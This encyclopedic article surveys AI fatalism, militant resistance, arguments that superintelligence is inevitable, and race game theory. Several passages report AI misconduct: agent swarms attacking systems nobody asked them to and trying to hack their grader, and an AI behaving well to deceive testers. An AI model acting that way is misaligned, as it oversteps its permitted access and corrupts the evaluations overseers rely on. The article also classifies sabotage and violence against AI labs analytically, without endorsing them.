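# Fatalism and Militant Resistance Toward Advanced AI: Origins, Spread and Effects on Policy

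## The two stances and the debate around them

Fatalism and militant resistance are responses to the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Fatalists believe superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does. Militants believe people must stop it, and they resort to sabotage, threats or violence. Peaceful opponents of AI belong to neither group. They expect argument, law and protest to make a difference, and their activities range from publishing criticism to campaigning for an outright ban.

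### Superintelligence and why people fear it

No one has built superintelligence yet, and people define it differently. Hardin (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, defines it in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than the definition above. Hardin adds that leading experts expect such systems in less than ten years. That forecast does not extend to a machine far beyond everyone at nearly everything.

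In the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, September 29, 2026), President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The legal definition did not change, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so a federal web page about "Super Intelligence" may concern ordinary software such as a spam filter. The order also started work on a new definition, which only Congress can put into law.

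AI is already very capable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that within four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, including his own. Models also find security holes in software and solve long-standing mathematical problems. Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits without human input between attempts, and that some of them beat published designs by a factor of ten or more.

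That coding ability is partly why some people fear that worse will come soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand the results. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems that no one had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

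In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that people may be unable to control AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned, meaning that it has the goals its makers intended. The gravest possible outcomes, human extinction and humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, are called existential risks.

Warnings from people who sell AI invite suspicion. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has accused some of the pessimists of wanting regulation that would shut out competitors. But some of those who give the warnings have made sacrifices. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 over his fears. A researcher quit Anthropic in 2026, warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes",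 according to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026). Anthropic itself has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race, according to *‘Beyond our control’* in The Business Times. These decisions don't show that the forecasts are correct, but they are hard to explain if the warnings are only a sales pitch.

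Experts disagree about the forecasts too, and knowing more about the technology does not settle their disagreement. Hinton has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini trace much of the dispute to rival views of history, specifically of how far past trends extend and whether technological change has a direction. Since their paper appeared in January 2025, AI has done much that sceptics doubted it could do, but people can still disagree in the way they describe about what society will make of such machines.

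### Three public appeals

Three open letters brought these fears to a wide public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than 30,000 people signed. The letter angered researchers who work on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, because they thought it gave speculative dangers too much attention. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes that quarrel and argues that the two supposed camps overlap and share many policy proposals. Looking back, Amodei objects instead that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from during a pause.

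The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, followed in late May 2023 with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton was among those who signed it. It contained no proposal, which probably made it easier to sign. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the experts' warning when he proposed steps toward global governance of AI.

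The demand grew stronger in 2025. On October 22, Bloomberg Government reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) that a new Future of Life Institute statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

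People who sign such letters may be very pessimistic, but they are not fatalists, because their request makes sense only if the outcome can still be changed. Unlike militants, they make that request publicly and by lawful means.

### Fatalism, determinism and p(doom)

In everyday speech, fatalism is resignation to something that seems inevitable. Philosophers usually mean a stronger thesis, that no one has the power to do anything other than what they actually do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* covers both senses. For the debate about AI, fatalism is more usefully defined in a way closer to everyday speech, as the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does, so trying to change it is pointless. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, considers a general version of this belief, that human choices never influence events, barely coherent. Fatalism about one particular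 outcome is coherent, because there are some outcomes, such as next week's high tide, that nobody can stop.

Determinism differs from fatalism. It holds that earlier events, together with the laws of nature, fix everything that happens, and human decisions are among those earlier events. A fatalistic soldier does not bother to take cover because he thinks a bullet either will kill him or will not. But whether it kills him may well depend on whether he takes cover, as the Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) points out.

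Ancient philosophers knew the soldier's reasoning as the Idle Argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't in either case. One or the other is fated, so seeing a doctor is futile. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover *because* you see the doctor. The same reply works if someone argues that superintelligence is either coming or not coming and that laws are therefore useless, since the laws may help determine whether it comes. A fatalist about AI needs evidence that the outcome would be the same under every policy people could adopt. Fatalists usually cite competition between companies and between states.

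Technological determinism is one theory that can be used this way. It holds that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. The theory concerns technology in general and need not lead to fatalism, because a person can accept it as a rough description of history and still think governments can delay or redirect a particular invention.

People also confuse fatalism with a high p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Suppose someone puts the chance of disaster at 95% without an international treaty and 45% with one, and thinks a treaty is only 10% likely. Her p(doom) is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%, or 90%, but she isn't a fatalist, because she believes a treaty would cut the risk by more than half. She may even spend her life working for one. A fatalist would give the same figure with or without the treaty, and that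 figure could be low. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a view of this kind when he objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster.

Personal helplessness also differs from fatalism. Efficacy is the belief that an action would work and that one can take it. A nurse may think a treaty would work but that nothing she does could help bring one about. She lacks efficacy but is not a fatalist, though she may behave just like one.

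### Fatalism that welcomes and fatalism that despairs

Some fatalists about superintelligence welcome it and say we should build it because it is coming anyway. Others despair because they believe nothing can help. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, is the best-known of the first group. He expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s and has called this humanity's "destiny". Fisher and Severini class him as a "strong" believer, someone who thinks AI will inevitably transform society. "Weak" believers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think this is only likely. His similar forecast holds only if superintelligence is technically possible and present trends continue. People could interrupt those trends, so the weak view, unlike the strong one, leaves room for choice.

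Fatalists who welcome superintelligence have to explain why anyone should hurry to build it if it will come regardless. They usually answer that who builds it first, and on what terms, is still undecided, so they are fatalistic about its arrival but not about its consequences. They often make inevitability claims, which are public statements that someone is certain to build superintelligence or to automate all work.

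Despairing fatalists believe that superintelligence is certain to come and certain to be a catastrophe, and that work on safety or regulation is futile. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief in inevitable doom both false and self-fulfilling. It could come true if enough people who might have prevented a disaster gave up.

Few people hold either form in full. In the same essay, Amodei calls humanity's passage through the arrival of powerful AI "inevitable", and in November 2026 he called stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable. But he insists that human choices largely determine how dangerous the passage will be, so he comes close to fatalism about whether powerful AI arrives but rejects it about what follows. Altman and Brockman leave even the arrival open. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human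 control, a preference that would be pointless if its arrival were certain.

### From criticism to violence

Opponents of AI differ in what they demand and in what they do to get it. The scale below measures only their methods, so someone who writes to a legislator asking for a permanent worldwide ban is near the top of the table, while someone who wants one data centre moved and burns it down is near the bottom.

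| What people do | Example | Militant resistance? |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | An essay against a company's plans | No |
| Lobbying for regulation or a ban | A campaign for a law against superintelligence | No |
| Lawful protest | A march past a company's headquarters | No |
| Peaceful civil disobedience | A sit-in that breaks trespass law | No |
| Damage to property | Arson at a data centre | Yes |
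| Violence against people | An assault on a researcher | Yes |

Militant resistance means sabotage, threats or violence meant to stop AI. The boundary lies between the fourth row and the fifth, and the attacks of April 2026 are past it. Threats count as militant even though they may damage nothing, because they work by making people afraid for their safety. The law alone does not set the boundary, since a sit-in can be illegal and still be peaceful.

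Protesters who sit down in front of an AI company's office door may be trespassing, and they make the company lose some working hours. If they damage nothing, threaten no one and let the police carry them away, their protest is civil disobedience. Lost working time alone is not sabotage, or every strike would be sabotage. The judgment changes if the protesters trap people inside or threaten those who try to pass.

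An artist who alters images to spoil AI training is harder to classify. The changes are nearly invisible to people, but a model trained on the images learns the wrong lessons. The artist intends that harm, so "sabotage" is a natural word for it. But the pictures are the artist's own, no one has a right to clean training data from them, and only developers who take them are harmed. The artist is usually trying to protect a livelihood rather than stop AI. On balance, this belongs with peaceful resistance, while breaking into a company's systems to corrupt its data would be sabotage. Reasonable people could disagree about how to classify a mass campaign of altered images with the declared aim of making AI training impossible.

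Some attackers are anti-technology extremists, who believe that people must destroy modern technology as a system, by violence if needed. For them, an AI laboratory is one target among many. Militants also matter to peaceful campaigners because a movement's radicals can raise or lower support for its moderates, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. Radicals may make the moderates look reasonable, or they may discredit everyone who shares the cause.

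### Labels that mislead

"Doomer" is a mostly pejorative label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe. It is applied to people who despair, militants and people campaigning for a treaty, so it is a poor guide to what any of them believes. Amodei's remarks show how loosely the term is used. In January 2026 he urged readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant quasi-religious thinking about AI as well as belief in certain doom, and in September he complained that Anthropic's own warnings had drawn the same accusation. In January he was partly objecting to apocalyptic framing, which presents AI mainly as the approaching end of humanity or of the present order and which people can avoid even if they think disaster is likely.

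"Accelerationist" is more likely to mislead, because it refers to two groups with almost nothing in common. In writing about the technology industry, it means a supporter of faster AI development, often a follower of "effective accelerationism", a movement that treats unrestricted technological progress as the answer to poverty, war and climate change. In research on terrorism, it means an extremist, typically a white supremacist, who uses violence to hasten the collapse of society. A security report that warns of accelerationist attacks on infrastructure is about the second group.

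### The open questions

Definitions leave open how strong the case for inevitability is and whether people who expect catastrophe really do give up. They also leave out what attackers have done so far, what turned their opposition into violence, and how fatalist and militant ideas reached them and others. People also disagree about whether predictions of catastrophe move people to act or only frighten them, whether AI is becoming a quarrel between political parties, and whether warnings and inevitability claims have changed any laws. They disagree too about whether violence against AI companies slows them down or mainly hurts their peaceful opponents.

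## The argument that superintelligence cannot be stopped

The usual argument that superintelligence will arrive whatever policies people adopt has four steps:

1. People invent whatever physics and earlier inventions allow, soon after it becomes possible.
2. When an invention promises a large enough reward, someone builds it.
3. Rival companies and states cannot coordinate to hold back.
4. Holding back therefore changes only who builds it.

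The fullest statement of this argument is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. It compares humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. The paper is about the automation of every job, which machines might achieve without being far more capable than the best humans. But the same reasoning applies to superintelligence, because it also promises a huge advantage to whoever has it.

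### Do inventions arrive on schedule?

Unconnected people often invent the same thing at almost the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add a recent case, estimating from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

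They also cite civilisations that developed apart as evidence that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

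The wheel is an awkward case for them. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built a straight road more than sixty miles long and had no carts to run on it. Some historians blame a lack of draft animals, but Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas and loaded cargo onto their backs. He also cites technologies that people invented and then lost, such as Roman concrete. (Drago co-founded a company that builds AI to assist individual people, so he has a commercial stake in this dispute too.)

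These cases refute the strict claim that every society invents the same things in the same order. They are weaker evidence against the looser claim that, under competition, valuable inventions come sooner or later. The Aztecs faced no threat from a neighbour with carts, whereas every AI company has rivals.

However, even valuable inventions can go undeveloped for a long time when nobody opposes them. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Lists of simultaneous inventions are also biased, because they include only things that people did invent.

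The aluminium case does show that one inventor's restraint achieves little. If Hall had given up, Héroult would still have had the process. But no law restrained either man, so the case is not evidence about whether such a law would have worked. Similarly, a researcher who resigns on principle probably delays AI very little, but it doesn't follow that a treaty would have as little effect.

### Technological determinism as a theory

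Technological determinists believe that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. A person can accept the second claim without the first. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts determinism in the sense that a society's technology goes far to explain its character. Rice needs shared irrigation, for example, while wheat suits family farms. Societies that farmed with ploughs, which reward physical strength, became more patriarchal than those that farmed with hoes. These examples support the claim that society adapts to technology, but they do not show that nobody chooses which technologies to develop. Keller rejects the Mechanize founders' conclusion.

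Most scholars of technology reject technological determinism. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, describe their field's rejection as conclusive and set out the rival view, that society shapes technology. But according to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, virtually everyone influential in American life who discusses AI, including computer scientists, presents it as a force beyond human control. The scholars have the stronger case on the general theory, but that doesn't settle the case of AI. Someone could agree that society shapes technology and still think that competition among firms and armies will produce superintelligence.

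The idea that superhuman machines are inevitable is much older than the current AI boom. Fisher and Severini trace it to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1983 that people could predict with more confidence that such machines would transform the world than how they would be built. Ten years later he added a social reason, saying that the rewards would be so large that competitors would do anything to build the machines first.

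Many versions of the argument extend a curve into the future, and forecasts of this kind have been wrong in both directions. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams predicted from the growth of coal output that progress would approach a vertical line by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%. AI's recent curve is steep, but it reflects what people did while they were trying to go fast, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen if governments tried to stop them.

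### Does a large reward guarantee a builder?

The Mechanize founders base their case mainly on the rewards of adopting AI. They argue that machines can in principle do any task, so a nation that declines to adopt AI will soon fall far behind. They also doubt that companies will stop at tools that assist workers, since a vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms unattended.

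Barnett and colleagues address two obvious counterexamples. Opposition nearly ended the building of nuclear power stations in the United States, and nobody clones people. They argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and dams do much the same job, and that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any edge and has been feasible for only about a generation. They think the real test is a technology that nothing else can replace, such as nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite efforts to limit their spread. They also cite earlier failures to control technology. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press, but Protestantism still grew. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within five years as the software spread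 online.

The claim was originally about technology in general but now covers only technologies that offer quick, overwhelming advantages. Drago calls this narrower claim unfalsifiable because its defenders can always say that whatever people gave up was not decisive. This criticism is partly fair. The point about cloning isn't an empty excuse, since it gives a reason that anyone can examine. But no evidence available now could count against the theory if restraint has to last for centuries first.

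Borretti (2026) argues in *On Inevitability* that if people lose control of superintelligence, the growth it creates will not go to them, so there is no reward for building it. Grace makes a similar point by comparing it to eating sand, which people around the world avoid without a treaty because hardly anyone would gain from it. If everyone thought that building superintelligence was suicidal, restraint would be just as easy. Not everyone does. The founders of Mechanize expect medical cures and abundance, and an executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% still sees an enormous reward. The strength of the incentive to build therefore depends partly on people's beliefs about the danger, which evidence can change.

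Borretti also asks how something inevitable can depend on so few people. He counts only two countries in the race and two companies at the frontier, both in the same city and spending hundreds of billions of dollars. The list is still short if Google and China's leading developers are added. Encryption was harder to control because anyone could copy the software for free. Advanced AI, however, needs specialized chips, and Carlsmith notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that very few companies occupy the critical points in their supply chain, among them the Dutch machine maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A government that wanted to stop frontier training could start with these companies.

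### Technologies that people held back

Grace lists technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics. The cases differ greatly in how long the restraint lasted and how widely it applied.

| Technology | What people did to restrain it | How well the restraint held |
|---|---|---|
| Strep A vaccines | US regulators barred human trials from the 1970s | It ended in the 2000s, after decades of delay |
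| Nuclear power | Regulation and public opposition slowed construction | Partly: France and China built many reactors |
| Fracking | Some countries, including France, banned it | Locally: the United States expanded it enormously |
| Genetically modified crops | The European Union restricted them | Locally: farmers in the Americas grow them widely |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists paused some experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety rules at Asilomar, California, in 1975 | The pause was short, but oversight continued |
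| Nuclear weapons | Treaties and pressure discouraged new arsenals | Partly: nine states have them, and many capable states do not |
| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty banned them | Partly: the Soviet Union signed it and ran a vast secret programme |
| Chemical weapons | Members of a 1997 treaty destroyed their declared stocks | Mostly: Syria used such weapons after joining |
| Human cloning | Many countries banned it, and scientists shun it | So far, yes |
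| Gene-edited babies | China imprisoned a scientist who made some | Mostly |
| Geoengineering and gene drives | Caution and protest have limited outdoor trials | Too early to judge |
| New recreational drugs | The law keeps legitimate companies away | Poorly: illegal chemists keep inventing them |

Her list also includes research on human subjects, which ethics rules slow but do not stop, and unfashionable fields that stigma may have held back. She admits that an outsider can hardly tell a neglected discovery in those fields from a bad idea.

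Delay is common, and so is restraint in one region while another goes ahead. Regional restraint supports the Mechanize founders' argument, since European bans on fracking did not stop it in Texas. Lasting worldwide restraint is rare, and the clearest example is cloning, which offers no quick advantage.

Only the weapons come close to meeting the test the founders set. Borretti points out that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons, so someone could have argued that their spread was inevitable, with more reason than people have now about AI. He is right that it wasn't inevitable, but limiting the number of owners is a poor model for a technology that might cause a global disaster the first time anyone builds it. Biological weapons are a closer match because the treaty bans them for everyone. That treaty had no inspections, and its worst failure was secret cheating.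 No case on the list is similar enough to superintelligence to prove whether people can stop it.

### "It will happen" and "it will happen whatever we do"

Someone who says that the nine o'clock ferry will sail tomorrow may well be right, because the crew will turn up, but the ferry would not sail if they stayed in bed. Her prediction is only about what will actually happen. To claim that it will sail whatever the crew does, she would need separate evidence about what would happen if they acted differently.

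The Idle Argument about the patient and the doctor moves from the claim that something will happen to the claim that it will happen whatever anyone does. People can misuse a forecast about AI in the same way. Someone may be almost certain that superintelligence is coming because she expects governments to do nothing. Her forecast would then be no reason for governments to do nothing, since it already assumes their inaction.

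Barnett and colleagues give reasons why the outcome would survive opposition, so they don't simply make this mistake. But they end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds this absurd, arguing that a cause bound to win needs no recruits. He compares them to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one.

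The founders answer that full automation is certain but its date is not, and that an earlier date means earlier cures. This makes the job advertisement coherent, but opponents can use the same reasoning. If an engineer's work can bring the date forward, a regulator's work can push it back. Whether anyone *should* bring it forward depends on whether full automation is good, and it could be inevitable without being good. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett himself guessed that there was a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years. The founders now reply that redistribution would share out the wealth.

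### The race as a game

Rivalry is the most serious reason to think opposition would fail. According to this argument, if the United States stops and China doesn't, the United States loses and the world gets superintelligence anyway. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates when this reasoning works.

Two states each choose to race or to hold. A state that races alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. Any race, by one state or by both, carries a probability *p* of a disaster that costs each of them 100. If both hold, each gets 0. One state's expected payoffs are then:

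| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds** | 0 | −10 − 100*p* |
| **State races** | 10 − 100*p* | −100*p* |

If the rival races, a state does better by racing too, because holding would lose it 10 without reducing the danger. Mutual racing is therefore stable at any *p*, because neither state gains by changing its choice alone. If the rival holds, racing gives a payoff of 10 − 100*p*, which is better than the 0 from holding only when *p* is below 0.1.

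Below that level, each state does best by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who think a race is unavoidable usually have it in mind. Above 0.1, both states racing is still a stable outcome, but both holding back becomes stable too.

With *p* = 0.2, racing alone now yields −10, racing together −20, and holding while the rival races −30. Let *q* be the probability the state assigns to its rival racing. Its expected payoff is −20*q* − 10(1 − *q*) if it races and −30*q* if it holds. Racing is better only when *q* is more than 50%. The general threshold is 1 − 0.1/*p*, so at *p* = 0.5 a state should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to race.

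Now suppose each government thinks the other is 60% likely to race. Both race, and each ends up with −20. If each had thought the other only 40% likely to race, both would have held back and ended up with 0. Only their beliefs differ between the two cases. An adviser who convinces both governments that a race is inevitable can therefore cause one, and will afterwards appear to have been right.

Grace analysed a game with the same structure in 2022, with a 50% chance of doom, and found that each player should copy the other. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, compares such situations to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who doubts his partner hunts a hare instead. Carlsmith warns that if each side assumes the other will obviously defect, both may well defect.

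Fisher and Severini reach a similar conclusion without a model. They write that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believe it is. Borretti describes this happening inside a company, where an executive who is sure that superintelligence is coming soon concludes that his own firm had better build it first.

A prediction of a race can be self-fulfilling only under some conditions. When *p* is below 0.1, the states race whatever they expect of each other, so the prediction is correct but does not cause the race. Governments can also disagree about the danger. One that puts *p* at 0.05 will race regardless, and a rival that puts it at 0.2 and knows this should then race as well, so one unworried government is enough to start a race. Preventing it would require persuading that government that the danger is real, because reassuring each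 side about the other's intentions would not help.

In the game, a second racer also adds no danger. Suppose instead that each state's project has an independent 20% chance of causing the disaster. The risk when both race rises to 36%, so a state's expected loss is 36 if it races alongside its rival and 30 if it holds. Each state should then hold even if it is certain that the other will race. Carlsmith makes the general point that if two projects can fail separately, holding may be the only rational choice for both.

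### A fuller model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed game to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Their model has two states, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. The state that is further ahead is likelier to win, and racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's chances. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, and a winner that paused has none. A state's expected payoff is

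P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*].

Here *s* is the state's chance of avoiding catastrophe if it wins, which is 1 if it paused and 0.85 if it raced, and *s′* is the rival's chance if the rival wins. *C* is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* equals 1, the loser of a safe race gets nothing.

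The formulas give two thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. If the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times that value, each should pause whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, either both racing or both pausing is stable, as in the simpler game. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If uncertainty doubles instead, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the contest.

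The pattern can be worse when rivals are unequal. A state with a long lead may pause because it expects to win anyway. The state behind it may race recklessly, even if the two trust each other, because it has no other chance of winning.

The upper threshold is low, since most people would probably say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. On these numbers, a government that believed in a 15% risk of extinction should pause even if its rival did not. No government has paused, which suggests that governments don't believe the figure or that the model leaves out something important.

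The model leaves out a good deal. Each state is a single rational actor, with no elections or lobbies, and the race ends as soon as one state succeeds. The 15% is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues also assume that pausing removes all danger, and that when both states pause, one of them still goes on to win safely. Their "moratorium" is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a ban on building superintelligence. They don't model verification, and say only that a policy must serve a state's interests to be feasible and could still fail if there is no way to check compliance.

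They also argue that the conditions for a moratorium are closer to being met because governments see more danger than they used to. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November. This evidence shows concern, but it doesn't show how large an advantage a government would give up to avoid the risk, which is the quantity the model requires.

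### What rivals can check

Under an agreement, each state has to judge whether its rival is secretly racing, rather than whether it will race at all. In the simple game at *p* = 0.2, a state does best to keep holding as long as it thinks the chance of cheating is below 50%. Inspectors would not need to be perfect, but they would have to keep both sides' estimates of that chance below 50%.

Inspectors can monitor hardware much more easily than algorithms, because frontier training needs specialised chips in large data centres that draw a great deal of power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a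 half. A pause might slow algorithmic progress by cutting off experiments, while AI that does research could speed it up. Limits on computing power would have to tighten every year to stay effective.

He sees another difficulty if states want to resume development once it is safe. Someone has to judge whether the next step is safe, which may require access to a country's most valuable technical secrets. A regulator can do this within one country, but the United States and China would each expect international inspectors to leak its secrets. He estimates that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building a world-threatening system. He doubts that a pause could last for decades, and worries that enforcing one could concentrate power dangerously.

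These odds may change. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that could make AI harder for governments to restrain later. If restraint gets harder with time, officials who put it off because they think it is impossible may eventually be right.

### If someone builds it anyway

Even if superintelligence is certain to arrive one day, its date is still open, and Barnett and colleagues allow that people may be able to delay a transformative technology. Borretti points out that calling something "inevitable" leaves the timing unclear, because the word covers the whole future of humanity. Everyone will die eventually, but nobody takes that as a reason to die today. He suggests attaching a number of years to any such claim. People can test a claim that superintelligence is "inevitable within ten years", and policy might change whether it comes true.

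People may also be able to change the order in which technologies are invented. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes this approach as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that improve safety. Drago offers renewable energy as a precedent. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power when neither could compete with coal, and both became cheap. *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, applies the idea to AI, arguing that it matters which capabilities come first and where. But research that makes AI more reliable can also make it more powerful, and Drago concedes that steering technology this way is hard.

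The last step of the argument is that restraint changes only who builds superintelligence. If one developer is more careful than another, which one builds it first matters a great deal, and a careful developer that drops out could make things worse. This is the best reason for a cautious company or country to keep racing. In an example with invented figures, Carlsmith puts the chance of extinction at 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Winning the race instead of losing it would then lower the risk by 10 percentage points, while avoiding the race would lower it by at least 40.

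Keller, who expects AI to transform society and does not want the United States to halt progress alone, illustrates the point with the end of the British Empire. Britain could not have kept its colonies forever. The American colonies left early, while Canada and Australia became independent over generations. India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands.

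## Resignation among people who expect catastrophe

Someone who expects competition to produce superintelligence, and superintelligence to kill everyone, may conclude that nothing can be done. To reach that conclusion, she also has to believe that time is short, that researchers will fail to make the technology safe, and that governments won't step in. She is more likely to reach it if the people around her agree.

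### From "likely" to "hopeless"

People often shorten their expected timelines before they become resigned. In *AI catastrophe more like a genocide*, a long-time reader of science fiction recalls that superhuman machines were an abstract idea to him for decades. By 2025, they seemed likely to arrive around the time his children went to college and he retired. A contributor to the forum discussion *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* cut about 20 years from their forecast within a few months and compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis.

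A short timeline leaves less time to learn from mistakes, though it does not in itself make AI more dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, centred his technical argument on the problem of learning from mistakes in *AGI Ruin*, a list he published in June 2022. Engineers normally improve a design after it fails. If an AI is capable enough to kill everyone and has the wrong goals, nobody survives to improve it, so its makers must succeed on what he calls the "first critical try". They can practise on weaker systems, but some faults may appear only in stronger ones. For example, an AI can behave well to deceive its testers only if it is clever enough to think of doing so.

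Yudkowsky thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He would also settle for an imperfect result, a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to reconstruct the reasoning of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, from a podcast interview. In their reconstruction, he argues that permanent control of superintelligence would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. Nobody has ever managed that, and one mistake could be final, so he compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine. This is a good argument against a guarantee of safety, but airliners have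 no such guarantee either. To conclude that disaster will follow, he also needs the claim that small risks will keep recurring until one of them is fatal.

If time is the main shortage, governments could provide more of it by halting development. Yudkowsky doubted this in his 2022 list, arguing that if the leading developers held back, weaker ones would catch up within a few years unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. Pessimists later had more reason for doubt. The 2023 open letter did not produce a pause, and by March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on to using AI for work and planning birthday parties. The subject has since returned to the news.

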